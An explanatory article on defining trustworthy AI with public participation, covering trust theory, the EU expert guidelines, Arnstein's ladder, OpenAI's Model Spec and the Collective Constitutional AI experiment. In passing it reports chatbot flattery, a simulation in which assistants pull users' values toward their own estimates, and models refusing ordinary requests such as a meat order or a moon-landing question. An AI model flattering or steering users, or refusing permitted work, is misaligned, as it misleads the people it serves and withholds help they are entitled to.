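# Defining trustworthy AI with its users: public input, user testing, learning from large-scale use, and expert certification

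## What trustworthy AI means and who can set the standard

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that deserves the trust people place in it. Governments, companies and researchers apply the phrase to many kinds of systems, including chatbots, loan-scoring software and driverless cars. They largely agree on the broad qualities such a system needs, such as safety and fairness, but much less on what those qualities require in a particular case or who should decide. Experts can write a standard and check systems against it. The people who use a system or are affected by its results can also help decide what it should do and judge how it behaves.

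### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, so it is possible to trust someone who doesn't deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* makes this distinction for relations between people. Trusting someone means counting on them to be competent and willing to do a certain thing, while accepting the risk that they will let you down.

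It is less clear that anyone can trust a machine in this sense. Many philosophers hold that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. A broken alarm clock only disappoints its owner. A chatbot may be closer to the clock, with any real trust going to the company behind it. Other philosophers hold that people trust whenever they see little risk in relying on something. This weaker definition is enough for most practical questions about AI. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) applies the distinction between trust and trustworthiness directly to AI, treating trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as something users grant or withhold. Users can therefore trust an untrustworthy system or withhold trust from a trustworthy one.

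People sometimes trust medical advice that doesn't deserve it. In the experiment reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell AI-generated answers from doctors' answers. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' (slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant). Chatbots have changed a good deal since 2024, but the worrying part is that readers rated poor answers highly.

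Driverless cars could be an example of the opposite case, trustworthiness without trust. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in one. The survey doesn't measure how well the cars drive, but if a given car does drive safely, most Americans would still not trust it. Among people who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. Perhaps the ride reassured them, or perhaps only people who were already comfortable chose to ride.

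*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) links misuse of a system to trusting it more than it deserves, and disuse to trusting it less than it deserves. The paper calls trust "warranted" if changing how trustworthy the system is would change how much people trust it. By that test, much of the trust in the medical experiment looks unwarranted, since low accuracy did not pull the ratings below the doctors'. Even trust in a reliable chatbot is unwarranted if someone believes it only because it writes confidently, and that person avoids harm only by luck.

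Users cannot observe a system's trustworthiness directly and have to infer it from cues. One cue that ought to help is the explanation a system gives for its prediction. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, reports a number of studies in which explanations made people rely more on the system even when its predictions were wrong. A high approval rating therefore cannot establish by itself that a system is trustworthy.

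### Seven requirements, and what they leave open

An influential attempt to list what a system needs in order to deserve trust is the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The European Commission had appointed the group to advise it. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it through an open consultation, and presented the final text in April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in that text, is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

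- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and humans keep proper oversight of the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and someone can trace and explain its decisions.
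- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and its makers involve the relevant stakeholders throughout its life.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, future generations included, and does not neglect other living things.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

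In July 2020, after a trial with outside organisations, the group turned the requirements into a checklist with which developers and deployers assess themselves.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) divide trustworthiness differently. *Trustworthy AI*, their review for people who build such systems, lists eight aspects: robustness, generalization (coping with data unlike the training data), explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy and accountability. Human oversight and the environment are not listed separately. The review also warns that the aspects can conflict, so improving each one separately does not guarantee a more trustworthy system. For example, a detailed explanation of an output may expose private data, and trying to make a system fairer may make it less accurate for some groups.

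Even a single requirement leaves a lot undecided. On fairness, the guidelines state that "unfair bias must be avoided". Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, 800 in the first group and 600 in the second would repay, and the lender has a model that predicts repayment perfectly. If it approves everyone who would repay and no one else, the approval rates are 80% and 60%, and the second group can complain of unequal access to credit. If it insists on 70% for both, it turns away 100 people in the first group who would have repaid and lends to 100 in the second who will default. The model makes no errors in either case, so better engineering cannot settle which policy is unfair, and somebody has to decide.

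Chatbots raise the same difficulty in a less numerical form. When a user asks for an account of a political dispute, a fair answer might give each side equal space or space in proportion to its evidence. Even a developer who sincerely wants to be fair has to choose between the two.

### Users, affected parties and the public

"The people" who might help with such choices fall into groups with different interests. An end user operates a system directly, for example by chatting with it. An affected party is anyone for whom the system's output has consequences, whether or not they use it. The general public is everyone, including people who have no present connection to the system but may still care, as citizens, about what it does.

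In lending, the bank's staff are the end users and the applicants are affected parties. Li and colleagues note that the two groups even want different explanations, with bank executives looking for defects in the credit system and rejected applicants wanting to know the reason and how to qualify next time. With driverless cars, the passenger is the end user and a pedestrian is an affected party. Pew sampled the general public, and only 5% had ever ridden in one.

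A method that reaches one group can easily miss another. A recruiter may be delighted with software that cuts 400 applications to 20 in a minute. But the recruiter's satisfaction is not evidence that the software works well for applicants, and a qualified applicant it rejected may never learn that it was used.

### Degrees of participation

Forms of public participation also differ in how much say they give people. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), the standard reference, sorts them into eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and she drew her examples from that programme, from urban renewal and from anti-poverty work. The right-hand column below adds chatbot illustrations that are not Arnstein's.

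| Rung | What citizens get | A chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that rubber-stamps plans | A user panel that exists for publicity |
| 2. Therapy | Activity meant to "cure" them rather than fix the problem | Classes in correct use, offered in reply to complaints |
| 3. Informing | Information that flows one way | The company publishes its rules |
| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no assurance that it counts | A survey or feedback form |
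| 5. Placation | Some influence through advice, while officials keep the right to decide | An advisory group proposes rules and the company chooses among them |
| 6. Partnership | Power to negotiate | Company and users must both agree to a rule |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of the seats | Users hold most votes on the body that approves rules |
| 8. Citizen control | Full managerial power | Users govern the system themselves |

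Arnstein called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She was especially critical of consultation. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else they could have. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was a possibility. Anyone who polls users about a chatbot runs the same risk, because people choose among the options they can imagine.

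Consultation sometimes changes plans. Planners in Denver had assumed that residents who bought from expensive local shops needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But nothing had obliged the planners to listen, which is why Arnstein placed consultation low on the ladder. She also admitted that the ladder is a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc.

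Co-creation is participation in which users' contributions can change what a system does, rather than only record their opinions. Arnstein's ladder has no rung by that name. Co-creation naturally starts just above consultation, where there is a definite process for using what users contribute to change how the system behaves. The developer may still have the final say at that point, so some co-creation is tokenism by Arnstein's standard, under which shared decisions begin at the partnership rung.

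### How a company sets a chatbot's behaviour

A chatbot's developer makes the choices that general principles leave open at several points, starting with a behaviour specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its document a constitution. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a Model Spec since 2024, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how it works. The Model Spec contains a small set of hard rules that no user can override, such as a ban on helping to make a bomb, and a larger set of defaults that apply until someone asks for something else. For instance, the model is normally not abusive, but a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one. Some defaults are firmer than others. Tone can shift as a conversation develops, but the model needs an explicit instruction to depart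 from truthfulness or objectivity.

OpenAI uses short examples to settle harder judgements. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first presses the user to justify the business ethically. Many people would decide that case differently. OpenAI acknowledges such disagreement and argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but not where people disagree about values. It adds that an instruction to be "helpful and safe" would leave the disputed cases to the model and give the public nothing definite to debate.

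Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and exercises to gather democratic input, and OpenAI reports that many changes have come from these contributions. On Arnstein's ladder, this counts as consultation or, at best, placation, because the company makes the final decision.

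A developer has to train a model to follow written rules. One common method is preference training, which adjusts the model towards responses that people, or another model standing in for them, rate more highly. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answer raters would prefer, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well on those predictions. The raters' tastes therefore also affect answers to requests they never saw. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully match its specification. Training may lag behind the specification, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong thing or miss situations that arise only in real use.

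After a model is trained, the company offering the chatbot can give it a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. A bank could use it to limit an assistant to questions about accounts, and a games company could use it to have the same model play a pirate. Under the Model Spec, a business's instructions outrank the user's but not OpenAI's hard rules. OpenAI has also promised never to use system prompts in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

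A developer can retrain the model, reword the system prompt or amend the specification at any time after release, so a chatbot can behave differently in May than it did in March under the same product name. Releasing a system, observing its use, revising it and releasing it again is called iterative deployment.

### Two routes to a standard

Expert certification is a formal statement by a qualified assessor that a system, or the organisation responsible for it, meets a published standard. Specialists usually write the standard, and the assessor checks evidence about the system or organisation against it.

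In user participation, the people who use an AI system or are affected by it help decide what it should do, for example by proposing or voting on rules. They also judge what it does, by testing it and reporting problems they meet in ordinary use. The standard comes from what they accept and reject, and the developer or a public body has to turn those judgements into requirements.

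## Reasons for and against letting users define acceptable behaviour

There are three separate arguments for giving users and affected parties a part in setting the standard. The first is based on what they know, the second on the kind of judgement involved in calling a risk acceptable, and the third on the fact that they have to live under the rules. The distinction matters because an argument can support listening to users without supporting letting them decide.

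### What users know

The knowledge argument has three premises:

1. Whether a system's behaviour is acceptable depends partly on where people use it and for what.
2. Users and affected parties know things about those circumstances that designers don't know and would not discover by testing before release.
3. A standard written without that knowledge will overlook some harms.

It follows that whoever writes the standard should draw on what users and affected parties know.

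In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) defend this reasoning and propose a way to act on it. People who think a system has harmed them would report it, and an organisation would pool the reports to look for patterns. One of their examples is software that writes up medical appointments. Clinicians who use it every day might notice that it tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A designer with no clinical experience might never think to test for that.

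Users can report what happened to them, but somebody else usually has to analyse the reports to find out how often it happens and to whom. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and thought it was a common side effect overall. Researchers then analysed the reports in the US vaccine database and found that the raised risk was limited to younger men. No patient could have learned that from a single case.

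A familiar objection is that lay people lack the expertise to judge a complicated technology. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on exercises in which members of the public test generative AI, connects this objection to a 1920s dispute between the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could judge the substance of public policy. Dewey replied that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Similarly, a user can know that a chatbot humiliated her without knowing how the company trained it.

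Dewey's reply works for harms that people can notice, but users miss some harms. Readers in the medical experiment described earlier did not rate the inaccurate answers lower, and users often like flattery that does them no good. Experts still need to test for the harms that users miss.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call such arguments instrumental because they recommend involving people to get better results. The two philosophers compare "democratic" approaches, in which affected people decide an AI system's rules, with "epistocratic" ones, in which experts on ethics and other norms decide. They find the instrumental case for democracy plausible but incomplete. Experts may have biases that disadvantage some group, and members of that group would probably not disadvantage themselves. But defenders of this argument have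 to show that the experts are biased and that a popular decision would be less biased. People also sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

A mathematical version of the claim relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If a question has a right answer and each voter independently has the same probability p, above one half, of choosing it, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With p = 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters more than 99.9% of the time.

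If p = 0.45, however, a majority of 1,001 voters is almost certain to be wrong. Real voters also influence each other, so a thousand people who have all seen the same viral screenshot provide far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts could appeal to the same theorem. The theorem also assumes an objectively right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about values that leads people to propose a vote.

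### How much risk is acceptable

Knowing all of a system's effects would not be enough to decide whether to release it. Suppose trials show that a chatbot for people with depression leaves 200 of every 1,000 users better off and 3 worse off. Experts can check those figures, but they can't establish by further measurement whether 3 is too many.

The value argument generalises from cases like this. Its first premise is that calling a risk acceptable means weighing harms against benefits, and often one person's interests against another's. The second is that technical expertise improves estimates of these harms and benefits but gives nobody special authority over how to weigh them. The conclusion is that technical experts should not decide alone, and that the people who will bear the risk have an especially strong claim to take part.

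Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, examined the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, focusing on AI in public services. Under the proposal, a high-risk system had to pass a "conformity assessment" before going on the market, and any remaining risk had to be "acceptable". Developers would make most of these judgements themselves, and for many high-risk systems they could choose whether to involve an outside auditor. In effect, the proposal treated a system as trustworthy if its developer had judged its risks acceptable.

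Laux and colleagues object that a verdict before sale cannot make a system trustworthy, because trustworthiness depends on continuing checks, communication and accountability. They also object that the word "acceptable" does not specify to whom. The proposal defined roles for providers, distributors and users, but none for the person about whom the system makes a decision. If an AI system rejected someone's benefit claim, that person would have been expected to trust the arrangement without having a role in it.

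The EU adopted a revised Act in 2024, so the criticism may not apply to the final law. But *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* explains that the adopted law still sorts systems by risk and assigns official signs of trustworthiness, such as the CE mark, on that basis. The question of whose judgement of risk should count therefore remains.

Some scholars of regulation would let experts decide what behaviour is acceptable. A well-known argument for this is that lay people and politicians regularly misjudge the costs and benefits of a new technology, so specialists should weigh them instead. That conclusion seems too quick, because someone who overestimates the chance of a harm needs better figures, and it doesn't follow that they should lose their say over how much the harm matters.

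Some evidence also suggests that lay people weigh benefits and risks sensibly. Laux and colleagues describe research for a group of British public institutions in which participants first asked what a government data project was for and whether it would do more than existing methods, before weighing its benefits against privacy and unintended consequences. In a Japanese study they also review, people trusted government chatbots less for questions about parental support than for questions about sorting waste. The EU proposal would have put neither use in its high-risk category, so people drew a distinction that the official categories missed.

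Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests an appealing compromise in which the public defines the values and priorities and experts handle technical implementation. But implementation also involves value judgements. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that a training objective or accuracy target can embed a trade-off between accuracy, safety, fairness and cost. An engineer who decides how many harmless messages a filter may block to catch one threat is making such a judgement. This division of work can succeed only if experts report these choices instead of treating them as details.

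The value argument also counts against relying on end users alone. If someone asks an image generator for a realistic picture of a colleague drunk at work, the user may be happy with it, but the colleague bears the risk. Bachmann and colleagues therefore count everyone affected as a stakeholder, which can include the public. Most of these people are not specialists, so the researchers suggest structured deliberation, or representation by bodies with technical knowledge, such as advocacy organisations and regulators. They add that different groups may deserve different weight at different stages.

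Letting a majority define acceptable behaviour can harm a minority. Laux and colleagues cite a study of crime prediction in which respondents minded missed offenders more than false alarms. Many criminal law systems have the opposite priority, accepting some wrongful acquittals to prevent wrongful convictions. If a popular vote set the threshold for a crime prediction system, the harm would fall on the minority of innocent people it flagged. Rights have to limit what a majority may accept on other people's behalf, and those limits cannot come from a popular vote alone.

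Other disagreements may not need a single answer. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, its research director Zarinah Agnew found that nearly one in five people consider a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable. A general rule on companion chatbots would impose one group's view on everyone else. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that developers too often treat such disagreement as a fault to remove. Most of the projects they review sought consensus and left little room for conflicting views, and two merged participants' contributions into a single set of principles. Preference training also narrows a model's answers towards the tastes of the group that supplied the ratings. Peter and Devlin would rather let communities shape models for particular uses, since a character in a video game and an assistant that advises voters need different rules.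 That helps when the consequences fall only on the people who chose the rules, but not when they fall on someone else, such as the colleague in the fake picture.

### Who is entitled to make the rules

Suppose a company's experts wrote excellent rules for its chatbot, better than any public process would have produced. Some people would still object that nobody had asked them. The legitimacy argument tries to justify that objection:

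1. The rules in an AI system restrict what people can do.
2. Restricting what people can do requires a justification.
3. Reasonable people disagree about which rules are right, so nobody can justify the restrictions simply by showing that the rules are correct.
4. A fair procedure in which everyone subject to the rules has a say would justify them.

One argument for letting users define acceptable behaviour is that people subject to rules should have a say in them. This argument doesn't depend on users making better decisions than experts.

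Steingrüber and Baum ask whether an AI system's rules coerce anyone. If so, the coercion comes from the people who wrote the rules, and the system is only their means. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat. A user who can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket is vegan. But if the assistant became the standard way to shop and avoiding it took great effort, its rules could well be coercive.

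This makes the legitimacy argument strongest where people cannot opt out. Laux and colleagues note that citizens often have no choice but to use and pay for a public service, whether or not they want AI involved in it. A loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's model either. The argument is weaker for a consumer chatbot with several rivals, but users may have less choice than it seems. Peter and Devlin observe that only a few wealthy organisations can train powerful models and that other companies build their products on them. Someone who switches assistants may therefore still be using the same model and meet the same refusals.

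Even where coercion is real, experts may be able to justify it. The legitimacy argument assumes that when it is uncertain which rules are right, only a fair political procedure can justify them. Steingrüber and Baum point to an alternative called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", a decision rule for moral uncertainty. It scores each option under several moral views, weights each score by how likely that view is to be correct, and picks the option with the highest total.

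The meat order can again serve as an example, with invented numbers. On the view that buying meat is wrong, complying scores −10 and refusing scores 0. On the view that the user's freedom comes first, complying scores 2 and refusing scores −3. If the first view has a 30% chance of being right, complying totals −1.6 and refusing −2.1, so the assistant should place the order. At 40%, the totals are −2.8 and −1.8, so it should refuse. The rule gives a reasoned answer under uncertainty, but a change of ten percentage points reversed that answer. Somebody has to choose the probability, and reasonable people would disagree about that too.

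A democratic procedure may also not be able to supply the missing justification. Any such procedure has rules, for example that every vote counts equally, and some people may reasonably reject them. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, because the procedure would need to be justified before it could justify anything else. Bachmann and colleagues propose that a deliberative council decide how much weight each group gets, which raises a version of the same problem because somebody has to decide who sits on the council. The problem is real, but it gives little reason to prefer experts, because somebody has to choose them too.

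In practice, people who disagree deeply may agree on very little. Almost everyone might accept the ban on helping to make a bomb, but they would probably disagree about the tobacco company's business plan, and a developer needs an answer for cases like that. If the developer decides them alone, it again risks imposing rules on people. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public input for at least some uses, together with safeguards against monopoly and against AI systems that all follow the same values. They leave open who should make which decisions.

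One round of public input would not be enough. Dai and colleagues argue in their reporting proposal that citizens in a democracy can choose a government and later object to what it is doing and withdraw their consent. They think people who live with an AI system also need a chance to object and withdraw consent after its release.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives a different reason to keep asking users what they find acceptable. It simulates people who each have an AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of their values. The estimate moves gradually towards what the person currently values, while the assistant's influence pulls the person back towards the estimate. When that pull was strong and did not adapt, people could get stuck with old values after conditions had changed. The simulation involved no real users, so it identifies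 only a possible mechanism. If something like it occurs, users' later approval of a system may partly result from the system's influence on them.

### Who counts as the public

All three are arguments for asking people, but the result depends heavily on who is asked. In August 2026 the computer scientist Jessica Dai held a workshop on public feedback for AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Dai's reflection on the workshop, *Who is the public?* (2026), distinguishes users from people whom researchers recruit for studies or polls, and from anyone who volunteers a report.

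Users and the general public can hold opposite views of AI. One speaker at the workshop presented poll results in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. People who dislike AI are presumably less likely to be customers, so a company that surveyed only its customers could sincerely but wrongly report that the public welcomes AI.

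Even "users" can mean different things. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot, or about using it for mental health support, became steadily more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Yet an OpenAI study of actual usage found that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship and social or emotional issues. These findings are compatible because a message count measures how often people do something, while forum posts reflect what they think is worth telling others. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so the forum is an imperfect guide to other ChatGPT users.

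Recruiting participants lets researchers choose a more balanced group and ask exactly what they want to know, but it limits participants to the questions the researchers thought of. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states. Nobody at the workshop was sure how this affects who takes part.

Volunteers can raise problems that no researcher thought to ask about, and they need not be users. But the number of reports depends on who bothers to report. Suppose a system harms 100 people in each of two groups, and half of the first group report it but only a tenth of the second. The administrator receives 50 reports from one group and 10 from the other, so harm looks five times as common in the first group even though it is equal. Social media distorts the picture further because complaints spread there when they are funny or shocking.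 ChatGPT's excessive flattery was easy to mock in a screenshot, but a dull fault that affects a small group could go unnoticed for much longer.

Whom to consult depends on the question. Volunteers can help find unknown failures even if they are unrepresentative, since one well-documented report can show that a failure happens. Estimating how common the failure is requires usage records or a proper sample. When a rule will bind everyone, customers and volunteers cannot speak for the rest of the public. Even a representative sample may contain very few of the people the rule would hurt most, so they need to be consulted separately.

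### Input and control

Asking the right people still doesn't give them any power. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of involvement to make its decisions look legitimate. In their example, cities require public workshops before approving a building project, but experts can treat the workshops as only a formality and ignore what people tell them.

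Users can have a real part in design and still gain little from it. In the 1970s and 1980s, large US companies adopted participatory design for office technology, bringing in the people who would use the products. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), this produced better products but was very unlikely to empower the participants. AI companies similarly get a lot of useful work from people who label images to prove they are human or correct a chatbot's mistakes, often without realising they are helping. Sloane and colleagues think companies should ask these people for consent, let them opt out and offer to pay those who agree.

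Similar doubts apply to projects that call themselves democratic. In *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, sarin and Bao (2024) observe that most "democratic" evaluations of language models only ask people to rate or rank answers. Peter and Devlin find that even the more ambitious projects remain consultative, and report that Anthropic adopted only one principle from a public exercise to draft rules for its model.

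The criticism from Sloane and colleagues shows that holding a consultation is poor evidence of legitimacy, but none of these objections shows that users should have less say. Sloane and colleagues want participation that fits its setting and, where the aim is justice, long-term partnerships. Publishing the results of a consultation helps, because outsiders can then compare what people asked for with what the company did. For example, critics could complain about the single adopted principle only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

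People have input when their views reach whoever makes the decision, and control when the decision-maker cannot simply overrule them, for example because a rule needs their approval or because they can force a company to withdraw it. The knowledge argument supports input, since a developer can learn from a report without giving up any authority. The legitimacy argument supports control, because a person who objects to living under someone else's rules is still in that position if the company can read her objection and then do as it likes.

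Control is harder to arrange, partly because the organisations best placed to hear complaints are not always able to act on them. Dai and colleagues note that a company that collects reports about its own chatbot can fix the chatbot at once, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside organisation cannot change the system and has to rely on publicity, legal pressure or lawmakers, though that can be enough. For example, the FairFare project pooled pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps, and its statistics helped the drivers to organise and influenced legislation. Rose imagines a more permanent body, a "People's Constitutional AI Council", that would move from public input to public oversight.

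It also matters which decisions people control. Bachmann and colleagues trace the choices involved in building an AI system, starting with whether to build it for that purpose at all and including the data, the labels and the training objective. A company might decide with a school authority that every pupil must use its chatbot, then let pupils and parents vote on how it speaks. Even if the company honoured the result, pupils and parents would have no say over whether the chatbot belongs in the classroom.

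## Turning public views into written rules for a language model

Training a model on what the public wants means turning thousands of opinions into instructions precise enough to tell a good answer from a bad one. Somebody has to decide whom to ask, what to show them, how to combine conflicting opinions and how to word the resulting instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried this with about 1,000 people. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and asked Americans to write rules and vote on them. OpenAI showed people in 19 countries several possible answers to difficult requests and asked which they preferred.

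### Writing a constitution by vote

The Anthropic project used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft answers according to the principles in a constitution. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human judgements about harm in preference training. Members of the public can write the principles because they are in plain English.

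For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company. They matched the sample to the population on age, gender, income and geography, but the company's tools did not let them balance it by race. They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably made the answers more useful, but it also excluded people who may have to live with AI systems without having followed the news about them.

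Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website for large online discussions. Polis users vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The instructions explained that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

The researchers started the process with 21 statements, seven of which they took more or less directly from Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without such examples, people were often confused and proposed things that a constitution could not achieve. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

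Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or too garbled to understand, and reworded others to keep them in. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything and a new constitution would not give it one. That is a sensible technical reason, but removing the statement also kept participants from voting on the policy question of whether a chatbot should inform on its users.

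### Finding rules that opposing groups accept

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", a measure that is higher when people who usually vote differently agree on a statement. With a simple vote count, a large group could have outvoted a small one on every statement. To identify groups, the software places participants who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two opinion groups.

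A statement's score is the product, over all the opinion groups, of the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with it:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

A standard way to estimate each probability from the votes is:

P(agree) = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only two members of a group vote on a statement and both agree, the estimate is 3/4 instead of 1.

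Suppose there is a group of 300 people and a group of 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 of 300 | 20 of 100 | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 271/302 × 21/102 ≈ 0.18 |
| B | 195 of 300 | 65 of 100 | 260 of 400 (65%) | 196/302 × 66/102 ≈ 0.42 |

Statement A gets more votes, but B has the higher consensus score because most people in both groups accept it. Multiplying the groups' probabilities gives each group something close to a veto, since the score can never be higher than the lowest probability.

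This protects a minority only if its members vote alike on many statements and so form a group of their own. For example, two groups of 500 might each have ten blind members. If all 20 reject a proposed rule that would make the chatbot harder to use with a screen reader, and everyone else accepts it, the rule still scores about 0.96.

The researchers worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They had not changed the training algorithm and thought it was more likely to work on a document of similar length. In effect, a statement needed a score of at least 0.723, far above Statement B's. With two groups, a statement could reach that threshold with about 85% agreement in each, or with near-unanimity in one and a little over 72% in the other.

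Many statements passed because participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, the gap between the "agree" and "disagree" shares was 75 percentage points. Some of this agreement probably comes from how general the statements were. Hardly anyone objects to "AI should be respectful", but people who accept it may still disagree about whether a respectful chatbot would tell a user that her novel is bad.

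Finally, the researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version gave more weight to objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than bad.

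### What the public rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one. Everything else was the same, including the pre-training data, the human ratings of helpfulness and the number of training steps. They then tested both models on knowledge and mathematics, and asked paid raters to chat with two models at once and choose the better response at each turn. Elo, the rating system from chess, turns these choices into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other.

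| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules did not make the model noticeably less capable. The researchers also describe the two models as equivalent on harmlessness, which is a little generous because the standard model scored 22 Elo points higher, a difference they call only just statistically significant. Their table labels the row "harmfulness" while their text discusses "harmlessness", so it is slightly unclear which model was less harmful. The gap is small in either case, because 22 Elo points correspond to raters choosing one model about 53% of the time.

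The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test that asks questions the text doesn't give enough information to answer and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. A question might mention an older man and a younger man and ask which of them is forgetful. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, including age, religion and nationality. The difference was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because of the principles on accessibility. But there was only one model for each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

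The models also handled controversial questions differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But on survey questions about political opinions, the public model seems to have declined to answer more often. As a result, its answers resembled those of every American political group 2 to 3 percentage points less than the standard model's did.

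The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and an impartial chatbot doesn't repeat its users' political opinions. This may explain why rules from a representative sample of Americans produced a model that sounded less like Americans. Testing how closely a model matches people's opinions can therefore give a misleading answer about whether it does what they want.

The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the public model followed its constitution. The model remained an experiment, and Anthropic's own constitution gained only the one principle mentioned earlier.

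### Choosing whose ratings count

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) later used the public constitution to test other models in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They studied the people who supply ratings for preference training, the best-known form of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often use whichever raters are easy to recruit, so some groups have more influence on the model than others. Sana and colleagues asked whether a model would follow the public's rules better if its raters were more representative of the public.

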